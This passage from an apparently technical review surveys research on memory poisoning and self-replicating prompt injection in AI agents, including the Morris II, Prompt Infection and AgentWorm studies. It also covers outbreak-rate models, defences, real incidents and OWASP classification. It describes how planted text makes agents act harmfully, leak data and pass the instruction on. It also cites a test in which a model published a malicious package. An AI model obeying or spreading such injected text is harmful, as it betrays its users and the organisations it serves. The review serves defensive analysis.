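In the study with the longest task sequences, *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted text in a single tool result and followed it through 155 sequences, using five memory systems and a new session for each task. In sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed different kinds of work, the action the text called for became rarer as sessions passed in four of the systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at about 15% of tasks, including those more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta supplies a core block of memory to every session.

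Yang and colleagues then filled the memories with about 50 harmless conversations before planting anything. With Letta, the agent read the planted text in 8% of tasks in later sessions, down from 56%, and never acted on it. With Memora, another system, the share of tasks affected fell only from 8.4% to 5.3%, and 45% of the sequences still contained at least one harmful action. A full memory can therefore protect an agent, but the degree of protection depends on the memory software.

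Two other studies also found that the effect partly fades. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code after zero, two and four unrelated sessions. Among cases where the agent had stored the planted rule, the share in which it later followed the rule fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates overstate the risk from a typical attempt, because the agent did not always store the rule. *MemPoison* (2026) increased the number of stored records to 500 in the memory systems Mem0 and MemGPT. The corruption rate was still 39% to 44%, though a different search method in Mem0 reduced it to about 21%.

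Memory systems merge and rewrite entries, which could erase planted text but can also spread it to more entries. An agent that acts on a planted entry may record the action in a new one. In Yang and colleagues' runs with ordinary planted text, agents read such text in some sessions, and in 18% to 40% of those, depending on the system, they read at least one entry that had picked it up after the original session. Deleting the first bad entry may leave these later entries in place.

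### Whether newer models ignore it

The evidence for this objection is mixed. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of memories meant to change an agent's actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5% of them through its own memory tool, while GPT-5.5 saved 91.5%. But once a memory was in the context window for a related request, Sonnet 4.6 acted on it 60% of the time, so a model that rarely saves such memories may still act on them.

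Newer models were not reliably more resistant. GPT-5.5 acted on related memories about as often as GPT-5.4 did. In Xie and colleagues' tests, attacks had the lowest overall success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, a small and older model, and the highest against DeepSeek V4 Pro in all three applications. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 access to web pages with instructions inside an image. The model made the attacker's choice in a later session in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% after a clean image. None of these studies tested GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, so their resistance to stored text is an open question.

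Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attacks on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. They had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so these results confirm that the problem exists in real products but are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

A user may not notice when a stored rule takes effect. In Wang and colleagues' main study, the agent produced complete work containing the attacker's choice, with no visible irregularity while doing so, in 56% of the cases with a stored rule, averaged over four setups.

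### The company assistant's saved notes

To estimate how far one bad note could reach, a reviewer needs the number of later sessions n, the share q of those sessions related to the note, the chance r that a session reads the note, and the chance a that the assistant acts on it after reading. The last two differ between related sessions (r₁, a₁) and unrelated ones (r₂, a₂). The expected number of affected sessions is

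E = n × [q × r₁ × a₁ + (1 − q) × r₂ × a₂].

Suppose a clerk starts five sessions a day, someone checks the notes every 30 working days, and one session in ten concerns the supplier named in the note. Then n is 150, with 15 related sessions and 135 unrelated ones. The assistant loads its notes at the start of every session, so r₁ and r₂ are both 1. The table uses the action rates that Pulipaka and colleagues measured for two models, and compares this design with one where a separate model selects relevant notes.

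| How notes reach a session | Sessions that read the note | Sessions that act on it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sessions that act on it, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded every time | 150 | 17 | 29 |
| Selected for relevance | 32 or 33 | 10 | 14 |

These counts assume that the bad note already exists. Multiplying them by the chance that the model saves the note gives about one affected session per attempt for Sonnet 4.6 and 27 for GPT-5.5 when notes always load. The results are rough because each action rate comes from about 100 tests with planted memories. The number of people who share the notes affects the totals more than this uncertainty does. If 20 clerks used one set of notes, 3,000 sessions would load the bad one.

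An average can also hide large differences between planted entries. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents using the A-MEM memory system performed the planted action in 4.7% of later tasks after the long harmless history. If each task had carried that risk independently, about 55% of the sequences would have contained at least one such action, but only 31% did, because most planted entries never triggered the action and some triggered it repeatedly.

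The reviewer can replace the borrowed rates with measurements by sending a test email that contains a harmless invented fact, such as an unusual delivery day. Once the assistant has handled the email, the reviewer ends the session and checks whether the notes contain the fact and whether they show that it came from a supplier. In a new session, the reviewer checks whether the fact reaches the context window and whether the assistant relies on it when a clerk asks about deliveries. Repeating this last step after 50 ordinary sessions would show whether the note's effect fades. Checking the notes every week instead of every 30 working days would reduce n from 150 to 25, if the person checking can tell which notes came from outside.

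## Judging whether injected text can copy itself from agent to agent

On its own, a bad note in the company assistant's memory affects only the sessions that load it. It can spread to other agents if the assistant copies the note into a message, and a supplier's agent reads that message and repeats the note in messages of its own. An injected instruction that makes models copy it this way is a self-replicating injection, which researchers often call a worm, after the programs that copy themselves between computers.

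Injected text spreads from agent to agent only if one agent reads it and reproduces it in its output, and another agent reads that output and does the same. If only people read an assistant's replies, the text doesn't spread to other agents, even if the assistant copies it into every reply. It also stops spreading if an agent's summary keeps the harmful request but drops the instruction to copy it.

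Text that copies itself from agent to agent differs from a cascading failure, OWASP's name for one fault that spreads and grows across connected agents. Suppose an injected instruction makes the company assistant cancel an order. A warehouse agent then releases the stock, and a billing agent issues a refund. The harm has reached three agents, but only the assistant read the injected text. Text can also copy itself through many agents that lack the permissions to do anything harmful with it. A check on refunds would limit the cascade but wouldn't stop the text from copying itself.

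### Two experiments from 2024

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, tested self-replicating text on email assistants that retrieve old emails to help draft new ones. They called it Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. In the notation used earlier for the agent loop, M is the model. An injected text x copies itself if

M(a, x, b) contains x,

where a and b are the ordinary text around it. The output can then serve as the next model's input, and x survives again.

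The researchers gave each of 20 simulated employees a mailbox of 100 real emails from the energy company Enron, added one hostile email to each mailbox, and ran 3,000 drafting tasks on Gemini 1.5 Flash. They measured how often retrieval selected the hostile email, how often the model copied its text word for word, and how often the draft disclosed private details from other emails. With 20 emails in the context window, the combined rate was about 20% for replies and for drafts the assistant expanded. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote a new email from a subject line alone, because retrieval found the hostile email less often.

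Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails. It can spread only if the user sends the draft and the recipient uses a similar assistant. The test mailboxes were also so small that the 20 emails given to the model for each task made up about a fifth of the mailbox. In a mailbox of 10,000, the hostile email would compete with far more messages for those 20 places, though an attacker could tune it to make retrieval more likely.

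A second test followed the text through chains of 20 assistants. Up to the eleventh assistant, they copied the text and disclosed data more than 90% of the time. By the twentieth, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model read. The rate also varied by model, staying near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but falling to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers supplied the hostile email at every step, so these figures measure how well models copy the text, not how often a chain of 20 would form.

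The email program chose the addresses, so the private details went to the next recipients rather than back to the attacker. This makes Morris II better suited to embarrassing people than to stealing from them. The 2025 conference version of the paper, also called *Here Comes the AI Worm*, renames the worm RAGworm.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied teams of agents inside one application. The first agent read a hostile document, and others, such as a summariser and an editor, worked on its output. Using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, they compared self-replicating text with text that only asked the first agent to pass on a command.

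With GPT-4o, self-replicating text had only a modest advantage when all the agents could see the whole conversation. Its success rate was about 14% higher than that of non-replicating text for scams, malicious links and manipulated content. For data theft involving more than three agents, non-replicating text did about 8% better, probably because copying gave each agent an extra task that it could get wrong. Replication made a much larger difference when each agent saw only part of the conversation. Non-replicating text rarely got past the second agent, while self-replicating text kept spreading, though its success rate was about 20% lower than in a shared conversation.

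Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. They started each simulation with one compromised agent, so they did not test how the text would get in. The text reached every agent after an average of 4.7 turns in the town of 10 and about 10.7 turns in the town of 50. The number of turns grows more slowly than the number of agents in any process that nearly doubles at each turn. Perfect doubling, for example, would take four turns to reach 10 agents and six to reach 50. Lee and Tiwari instead describe the pattern as more efficient spread in larger towns.

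The agents retrieved three memories at a time, ranked partly by a model's rating of their importance. When the hostile text could not influence that rating, the agents stopped retrieving it, and the outbreak ended after about three turns even though they still met and talked.

GPT-4o also spread the injected text better than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, the model had usually ignored the text. GPT-3.5 more often tried to comply but produced a damaged copy or an error. A more capable model may therefore be less likely to follow injected instructions but copy them more reliably when it does.

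### AgentWorm and the cross-platform study

The 2024 experiments used applications that the researchers had built themselves. In *AgentWorm* (March 2026), Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with more than 40,000 active installations. They ran it unmodified on an isolated network, in 2,250 trials with five models. A trial counted as a success only if the injected text survived a restart, caused a harmful action and appeared in the agent's later messages to others.

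By this measure, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. Each trial allowed up to three attempts. With DeepSeek V3.2, the first attempt succeeded 54% of the time, and retries raised the success rate to 78%. The researchers also followed 90 chains for up to five hops, where a hop is one transfer from agent to agent. Chains lasted 3.0 to 4.8 hops on average, depending on the route the text took.

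In their cross-platform study, published in May 2026, Zha and Wang tested the three agent frameworks whose storage they had analysed. They withheld the names while the maintainers worked on fixes. In each framework, injected text travelled three hops without any human action after the first message. It also travelled three hops across different frameworks without being adapted to each one. In another test, a message from an agent with few permissions led a more privileged agent to use its own permissions to carry out the attacker's request, which is an example of the confused deputy problem.

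Zha and Wang report that both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied 100% of the time. They do not give the number of trials, so the result shows that this kind of spread is possible but not how reliable it is. AgentWorm provides much better evidence of how often it happens, though on fewer frameworks.

Zha and Wang also propose a defence called RTW-A, which targets the write, read and action pattern behind stored injections. The application labels outside text, and everything the agent writes after reading such text carries the same label. Software outside the model then enforces four rules:

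- The agent cannot change the files that define its identity and policies.
- It cannot read labelled files back while it can still take high-risk actions.
- New memories load automatically only if they fit a fixed format and come from an allowed source.
- After reading outside text, the agent needs approval for high-risk actions, which include messaging other agents, or cannot take them at all.

They prove that under these rules no injected text can complete the pattern, however many agents are involved. The software blocks the read if the text returns through a labelled file, and blocks the risky action if the text arrives fresh from outside. The proof is short because the rules nearly restate the conclusion. It assumes that the software sees every relevant read and action, that labels persist between sessions, and that the model can never remove a label.

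Those assumptions are hard to meet, and the rules limit what an agent can do. The company assistant reads suppliers' mail all day, so under RTW-A it could not answer any of it without approval or a fresh context. In tests on one framework, the defence blocked every chain that Zha and Wang had demonstrated, and they say ordinary work continued. They have not yet published how much the defence slows an agent down. RTW-A looks most practical for agents that rarely need to read outside text and send messages in the same session.

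### How many new cases each case causes

Whether an outbreak grows depends on R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. A case is an agent that has read the injected text and passed it on. If n agents receive the message, a share r of them read it, and a share p of the readers pass it on, then

R = n × r × p.

The figures in the next examples are invented. Suppose 20 agents receive a message, 30% read it, and 10% of those pass it on. Then R = 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6. The first case causes 0.6 new cases on average, those cause 0.36, and so on. The expected total, including the first case, is

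1 + R + R² + ... = 1 / (1 − R) = 1 / 0.4 = 2.5.

The outbreak size of 2.5 is an average. If the agents respond independently, the first case causes no others in about 54% of outbreaks, and a few outbreaks are much larger than average.

If each agent sends the message to 20 others, 50% of them read it, and 20% of those pass it on, then R = 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2. The expected number of new cases doubles at each step, bringing the expected total to 63 after five steps. An outbreak can still die out by chance when R is above 1, and the probability of that here is about 18%.

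The calculation assumes that each case sends the text once to 20 agents that have not seen it, that all agents have the same r and p, and that nobody intervenes. In a company with 50 agents, growth would slow as the text reached agents that already had it. But an agent that stored the text and sent it every day would cause more cases than one that sent it once.

The table starts from the case where R is 2 and changes one thing at a time. These figures are also invented.

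| Control | Calculation | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 2 |
| Each agent can message only five others | 5 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fewer agents open messages automatically | 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The model copies injected text less often | 20 × 0.5 × 0.04 | 0.4 |
| A person stops half of the hostile messages | 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 1 |
| Agents cannot run commands, but can still send messages | 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 2 |

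Controls must prevent more than 1 − 1/R of new cases to bring R below 1. When R is 2, they must prevent more than half, because preventing exactly half only lowers R to 1.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues made a similar estimate for OpenClaw. They assumed that each agent contacts five others per round and multiplied five by the success rate, which gave 4.2 for MiniMax and 2.0 for Kimi. To stop the spread with MiniMax, controls would have to prevent more than 76% of new cases. In their simulation of 40,000 agents, cleaning up 5% of affected agents each round left more than 90% affected. Cleaning up half still left 37% to 58% affected. At that cleanup rate, the outbreak ended only when each agent had a single contact per round.

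These estimates probably overstate the speed of a real outbreak because they assume that every contact runs equally vulnerable software. Zhang, Wei and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, where the model also has other messages to process and people may notice the attack. However, their success rate lowers the estimates by excluding trials in which the text spread but the harmful action failed. Kimi agents passed the text on in 55% of trials, so counting spread alone would raise Kimi's estimate from 2.0 to about 2.75.

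The Morris II figure of one new assistant per five emails counts new cases per email, so it is also not a value of R. Suppose an affected assistant drafts 50 emails before someone removes the hostile message, and one recipient in 20 uses a vulnerable assistant. Then R = 50 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.5. If half of the recipients used one, R would be 5. Text that dies out today could therefore spread later if more people adopt vulnerable assistants.

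A single R can also hide a problem when agents differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* works through an example with two groups, in which spread within each group would die out but spread between them keeps it going. Suppose each affected office assistant causes 0.5 new cases among office assistants and 0.9 among purchasing agents. Each affected purchasing agent causes 0.5 new cases among purchasing agents and 0.4 among office assistants. A test of either group alone would find R = 0.5. With a and d for the rates within the groups, and b and c for the rates between them, the growth factor for both together is

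½ × [(a + d) + √((a − d)² + 4bc)] = ½ × [1 + √(4 × 0.9 × 0.4)] = 1.1.

The outbreak would grow by about 10% at each step. In the paper's own example, the factor is 1.092. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can store reduces it to 0.381. A company that connects its agents to another company's should therefore not rely on tests that each ran separately.

The hardest number to estimate is p. None of the four studies tested GPT-6 or Claude Fable models. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, injection rates ranged from 0.1% on the shared benchmark to 57% with the stronger coding attacker. Using those rates as p in the example would give an R anywhere from about 0.01 to 5.7. Neither test measured copying, so the range shows only how much R depends on the attack.

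### Which controls stop the spread

Models rarely repeat a message exactly, and each paraphrase may drop part of the injected instruction. In the AgentWorm tests, the text lost detail and sounded less authoritative after each rewriting. When a model had to reword the text, 74% of hops succeeded, compared with 96% on the best route. At 74%, only about 22% of chains would complete five hops, but an infected agent with five contacts would still infect 3.7 of them on average. Paraphrasing is therefore much more likely to break a single chain than to stop an outbreak with many branches, unless the text keeps getting weaker. Zha and Wang found that text optimised to survive summarising kept more of its effect, though they published no rates.

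Using different software also offers limited protection, which appears to depend more on differences in design than on brand. Zha and Wang's text crossed between three frameworks unchanged, but they had chosen frameworks with similar storage and messaging features. AgentWorm had to be adapted for Hermes Agent, which scans add-ons and loads their contents only when needed. The adapted attack succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the corresponding attack on OpenClaw.

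Restricting an agent's permissions has a larger effect, but only if it blocks the action the text relies on. In Zha and Wang's tests, an agent that could not send messages could still store the text but not spread it, and the reverse was true for an agent that could not write files. In the AgentWorm tests, blocking commands stopped every harmful action but only reduced the share of agents passing the text on from 76% to 70%. Those agents could still infect others that had more permissions.

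A sandbox, an isolated environment that the application discards after the session, stopped AgentWorm completely because AgentWorm has to survive a restart. Text that spread within one session might get through, as it did in Zha and Wang's test without file writing. A reviewer should therefore check both storage and messaging. Few owners seem to use even a sandbox, since none of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that the AgentWorm team found on GitHub had it turned on.

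Written warnings are weaker. The most specific security instructions that OpenClaw's owners use reduced AgentWorm's success rate from 65% to 37%, which leaves R at about 1.9 by the researchers' formula. Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that wrote it, but this alone reduced success by only 5%. Combining the labels with a special mark on agents' text stopped every attack in their tests. The mark alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after the researchers changed the attack. They used only handwritten attacks, so the combination still needs testing against automated attackers.

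Cohen and colleagues' detector checks for copying by comparing a model's input with its output and flagging unusual similarity. In their tests, it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless outputs. This check fits the problem well because it doesn't depend on what the hostile text says. Text that keeps its effect when models reword it would probably be harder to detect.

Some controls change how agents connect. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system, and four architectural defences together reduced the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. If copying fell by the same proportion, an R of 2 would drop to about 0.27. These rates cover injection in general, so a reviewer would have to measure copying separately.

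None of the experiments measured how often people notice the injected text and stop it. In Morris II, users have a chance to catch it when they have to send each draft themselves, and Lee and Tiwari point out that hostile text is often visible in the messages between agents. That visibility helps only if someone reads the messages, and people usually have agents write to one another mainly to avoid that work.

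The company assistant meets the first two conditions if it reads a supplier's email and can be made to copy the injected text into a new email. Whether another agent reads that text depends on who receives the new email. Every employee uses the same assistant, so text that works in one mailbox may well work in the next, and agents inside the company can't be assumed to be independent. Requiring approval for messages to several colleagues at once would reduce n where it is probably highest.

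The reviewer can measure n and r from mail logs by counting how many recipients have an assistant and how many of those assistants open messages automatically. The reviewer can also put a harmless, unusual reference number in a test email and search later outgoing mail for it. Mail programs often include the original message in replies and forwards, so text can spread even if the model never copies it. Removing quoted outside text before another assistant reads the message would prevent this, but that assistant would have less context for the conversation.

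### Evidence of spread outside laboratories

The published demonstrations of self-replicating injection all took place in controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Morris II did not demonstrate an uncontrolled outbreak in public email, and that AgentWorm did not demonstrate spread across the internet. None of the real incidents in the review's evidence table involves injected text that copied itself from agent to agent through models' outputs. The review was not an exhaustive search and covers evidence only up to 5 August 2026.

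Several real incidents involved both AI tools and software that spreads, but not injected text that copied itself. In November 2025, Shai-Hulud 2.0 compromised 796 packages of reusable code, which together had more than 20 million weekly downloads. It was ordinary malware that stole credentials and used its own code to replicate. A related worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, compromised about 323 packages in May 2026. It added commands to coding agents' settings so that its code would run again at the start of a session, and it looked for other projects where it could do the same. No model had to read or repeat an injected instruction for this worm to spread.

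In the Nx incident of August 2025, malware already running on victims' computers tried to use the coding agents installed there to search for sensitive files. In a case Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, a model in a security test published a malicious package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The package spread through those downloads, not because the systems copied the model's text.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experimental worm that runs a language model on computers it has taken over and uses it to generate an attack for each new target. In fifteen week-long runs on a contained network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run. It broke in through software flaws, so repairing those flaws would stop it, but a filter for injected instructions would not.

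| Case | Setting | What spread | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II, Prompt Infection, AgentWorm and the cross-platform study | Laboratory | Injected text | Models read it and passed it on |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | Public code packages | Malware | Its own code copied it |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | Public code packages and coding agents' settings | Malware | Its own code copied it |
| Nx | Public code packages | Malware that tried to use AI tools | People installed the package |
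| Anthropic's security test | Public code packages | A malicious package written by a model | Other systems downloaded it |
| Adaptive computer worm | Laboratory | Malware that plans with a model | It broke into other machines |

The lack of a confirmed outbreak is some evidence that injected text spreads less easily in practice than in the laboratory, where researchers choose the models, connections and settings. It is weaker evidence that no small outbreak has occurred, because a chain that affected two or three assistants and stopped would look like a few strange emails, which most companies would have no reason to compare. Research attention is also limited. Chu sorted 116 security papers published up to April 2026 by the part of the system they studied and how long the attack lasted. Only nine of the 144 resulting entries concerned slow or long-lasting attacks on groups of agents, their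 wider software supply or their governance.

If the company finds the same unusual text in mail from several assistants, it should keep the messages, the tool-call records and the models' full outputs before deleting anything. If a model copied the injected text, the text will appear first in that model's input and then in its output. If the text appears in the sent mail but in no model's output, a mail program or malware probably put it there.

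## Classifying the risk under OWASP's lists

A company that has traced a chain through its assistant must describe the problem to people who did not see the test, such as the programmers who will fix it, an auditor or a customer's security team. Many of them will expect labels from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security. Each of its "Top 10" lists describes ten major risks for one type of software, with examples and remedies. The list for applications built on language models has had three editions, named 2023, 2025 and 2026. OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025.

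Neither list has legal force. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for agents, points out that OWASP is neither a regulator nor a standards body, but says auditors and corporate buyers treat its material as a baseline. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats to agents, opens with a notice that it is not legal advice. A reviewer can use the lists as a shared vocabulary and to check for forgotten risks. They are less useful for counting problems, because a single attack chain can fall under several entries.

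### How the list for language models changed

OWASP (2023) drew on nearly 500 experts for its first list. They proposed 43 threats and reduced them to ten through several rounds of voting. Prompt injection ranked first, as it has in every edition since.

In its 2023 entry, OWASP attributed prompt injection to models not separating instructions from outside data, much as researchers do now, and so saw "no fool-proof prevention within the LLM". The entry equated direct injection with jailbreaking, called a model manipulated by indirect injection a confused deputy, and noted that the hostile text need not be visible to people. In one scenario, a web page leads a model to delete the user's emails through a plugin, then the usual word for a connected tool. In another, the model's reply includes an image whose address contains a summary of the conversation, the route that EchoLeak and GrafanaGhost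 later used.

These scenarios cover chained effects within a session, but the entry omits cases where an agent saves an injected instruction and reads it in a later session, or passes injected text to another agent.

The 2025 edition, dated November 2024, changed the surrounding entries more than the basic account of injection. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide presentation by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, summarises the 2025 entry for prompt injection in the same words that OWASP used in 2023. But its summary of excessive agency describes the agent loop, in which agents call a model repeatedly and use earlier outputs to guide later actions. The 2025 list therefore dealt with chained effects mainly under excessive agency. OWASP also added an entry for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the lists of numbers that retrieval compares.

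The new vector entry overlapped with the one for prompt injection. OWASP's *Agentic AI* lists indirect injection as a retrieval risk and refers readers to the vector entry for such risks. A reviewer who found an injected instruction in a supplier's file could therefore have filed it under either entry. The guide also presents memory poisoning as one of the main threats that agents add, which suggests that OWASP did not think the 2025 list covered it well enough.

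In the 2026 edition, released on 3 August, OWASP (2026) expanded the prompt injection entry to include persistence and agents' actions, and renumbered most of the list. The table shows the entries relevant to injected instructions and planted falsehoods.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM06 | LLM02 | LLM02 |
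| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Data and model poisoning | LLM03, as training data poisoning | LLM04 | LLM05 |
| Misinformation | LLM09, as overreliance | LLM09 | LLM07 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | No entry | LLM08 | LLM09 |
| Improper output handling | LLM02, as insecure output handling | LLM05 | LLM10 |

A finding labelled only "LLM06" could mean disclosure, excessive agency or, in the 2026 edition, unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing power). Reviewers should write the year after the number, as OWASP does in LLM03:2026.

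### What LLM01:2026 covers

LLM01:2026 covers any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that the input can come from a legitimate user as well as an attacker. Respan lists its possible forms: a retrieved document, a tool output, an image, an audio track, stored memory, or the model's own intermediate reasoning. Most of the company assistant's entry points are on that list. The model's reasoning belongs on it because earlier hostile text may have shaped that reasoning.

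OWASP names three conditions that make an injection more serious. The first is a shared context, in which the system prompt and untrusted content enter the same window with no enforced separation. OWASP notes that there is no clean equivalent to the parameterized query, which agrees with David C's argument about SQL injection. The second is persistent memory, which lets an injection survive into later sessions. The third is action by agents, which turns a manipulated output into a real change in another system.

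The company assistant meets all three conditions, but its owner has much more control over two of them. Any assistant that reads suppliers' mail has a shared context, whereas saved notes and a mail tool are design choices. Without them, the assistant could still write a misleading summary, but it could not retain the instruction until next week or send anything itself.

Injected text can spread from one agent to another only if the agents are connected, but the three conditions do not include such connections. A reviewer assessing that spread has to use OWASP's list for agents.

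### How other entries cover parts of a chain

LLM03:2026, excessive agency, is the weakness that lets a model's output lead to a damaging action, whatever caused the model to malfunction. OWASP names excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy as its root causes. If a supplier's email makes the company assistant send out a customer list, the fact that the model followed the email's instructions falls under LLM01:2026. LLM03:2026 covers the assistant's ability to open every customer's record and send mail without approval. If the assistant sent the list by mistake, with no hostile email, only LLM03:2026 would apply. Restricting the assistant's ability to send mail would have prevented both incidents.

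OWASP's entry on sensitive information disclosure, LLM02:2026, no longer covers only the final answer. According to Respan's account of the entry, data can also leak through tool-call arguments, reasoning traces, logs and even response times. By that definition, the company assistant discloses a customer's address when it puts the address in a query to the vendor's search server, even if its reply to the clerk is harmless.

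A planted falsehood can fall under three entries, none of which has to be prompt injection. In the 2026 edition, OWASP's poisoning entry, LLM05:2026, applies wherever an application ingests, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, so it covers a false bank account number in a supplier's price list. If an assistant repeats the number and a clerk believes it, the answer falls under misinformation, LLM07:2026. In 2023, OWASP called this entry overreliance and was mainly concerned with people who trusted a model too much. It now also covers wrong output that another program or agent acts on.

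LLM09:2026, vector and embedding weaknesses, applies if someone exploited the similarity search to get the file to the model. Respan explains that such attacks can work even when the retrieved text contains no instructions, which fits the planted texts that Zou and colleagues tuned for particular questions. But if the clerk asked about that supplier's prices and the search returned that supplier's price list, retrieval worked as intended and the label would be wrong. Programmers who relied on it would try to fix the search when the problem is in the file.

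LLM10:2026, improper output handling, covers what other software does with the model's output. OWASP distinguishes it from misinformation by whether the output is unsafe to use or simply wrong. Invicti, which sells security scanners, says in its post *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the entry now explicitly includes programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a reply. The company assistant's display does this when it loads a picture whose address contains customer data.

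Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in 2026, even though its scope grew. OWASP ranks risks across the whole field, so the rank is a poor guide to any one application. A reviewer who checked only the first five entries would miss automatic image loading, which was an essential step in EchoLeak.

### The list for agents

OWASP (2025) worked with more than 100 contributors on its list for agents. According to Invicti, OWASP's LLM list covers a model that serves as a component of an application, and the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools, memory and consequences in other systems. The lists overlap, because two of the three conditions in LLM01:2026 describe a model that acts in this way. OWASP's advice to read both lists is sensible for the company assistant, which answers questions as part of an application and also acts by sending mail.

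The table gives the published names, in which ASI stands for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. The last column shows the incidents that the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), links to the entries.

| Entry | What it covers | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, agent goal hijack | Text steers an agent toward someone else's objective | EchoLeak |
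| ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses legitimate tools harmfully | Amazon Q |
| ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | An agent inherits or passes on too much authority | None |
| ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or agent is malicious or altered | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05, unexpected code execution | An agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
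| ASI06, memory and context poisoning | False or hostile content shapes later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays agents' messages | None |
| ASI08, cascading failures | A fault spreads and grows across agents | None |
| ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because an agent recommends it | None |
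| ASI10, rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts against its owner | Replit |

ASI01 is the closest counterpart to LLM01. The hostile text may be in an email, a PDF, a retrieved document or another agent's output. LLM01 is broader because it also covers models without tools and changes in a model's behaviour that don't change its goal. For example, an injected instruction that makes a chatbot answer in the wrong language clearly falls under LLM01:2026 but may not fall under ASI01.

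Sotiropoulos applies ASI06 to the current context window as well as to long-term memory, and includes summaries, retrieved entries and outputs that an agent stores for its next steps. When a summary of a long session presents a supplier's request as company practice, ASI06 applies even if the company deletes the summary that evening. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* emphasises the agent's future behaviour, which is the better test for whether to add ASI06 to a finding that already has ASI01. If a hostile email affects only the next tool call, ASI01 is enough.

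ASI07 concerns the channel between agents. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description, and other agents send it privileged instructions. Encryption and proof of identity would prevent that, but they would not stop the kind of message Morris II relied on, which came from a genuine assistant with a genuine account. OWASP's summary of ASI07 also mentions a lack of "semantic validation", meaning that the receiving agent does not check whether a message's content is acceptable. A message from a genuine but compromised agent fits ASI07 only because of that missing check.

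ASI08 is the easiest entry to misapply because almost any attack with several steps can look like a cascade. Adversa AI, a security company, quotes OWASP's statement that ASI08 "focuses on the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". To qualify, a fault must spread across agents, sessions or workflows and cause measurable effects beyond the original breach. In Sotiropoulos's example, one security agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack, and other agents accept the alert and shut down systems that were never in danger. ASI08 would apply whether the false alert came from an injected instruction or from the model's own error.

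ASI08 needs a second label that identifies the cause, because programmers who see only "ASI08" know that something spread but not what to repair at the start. It also needs evidence that the harm grew. An assistant that searches for records and mails them out is a weak fit, because the attack has several steps but stays within one agent and one session. The cancelled order that leads other agents to release stock and issue a refund is a better fit. A bad note that many sessions load is a borderline case, because OWASP's definition includes spread across sessions. ASI06 describes the note itself, and ASI08 is worth adding only if the harm multiplies as the sessions act on it.

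In the January slides, the explanation of how ASI08 arises repeats almost word for word the one for ASI06, which is about false content in memory. This looks like an editing mistake, because the example and one-line summary for ASI08 on other slides describe propagation.

The examples that Sotiropoulos and colleagues give only partly support their claim that the ten risks "are not theoretical". EchoLeak and the Gemini memory attack were demonstrations by researchers, and the announcement names no incident for insecure communication or cascading failures, the two risks most closely related to spread between agents. This is consistent with the lack of a confirmed outbreak outside laboratories. A reviewer should still ask about both risks, but should not tell a customer that OWASP has documented them in real attacks.

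The launch announcement lists a "GitHub MCP exploit" under ASI04, the supply chain entry. If that means Invariant Labs' demonstration, the label is doubtful, because the hostile text was in a GitHub issue rather than in the server, and ASI01 describes that better. ASI04 suits a tool whose description someone has altered, because the component itself is then hostile.

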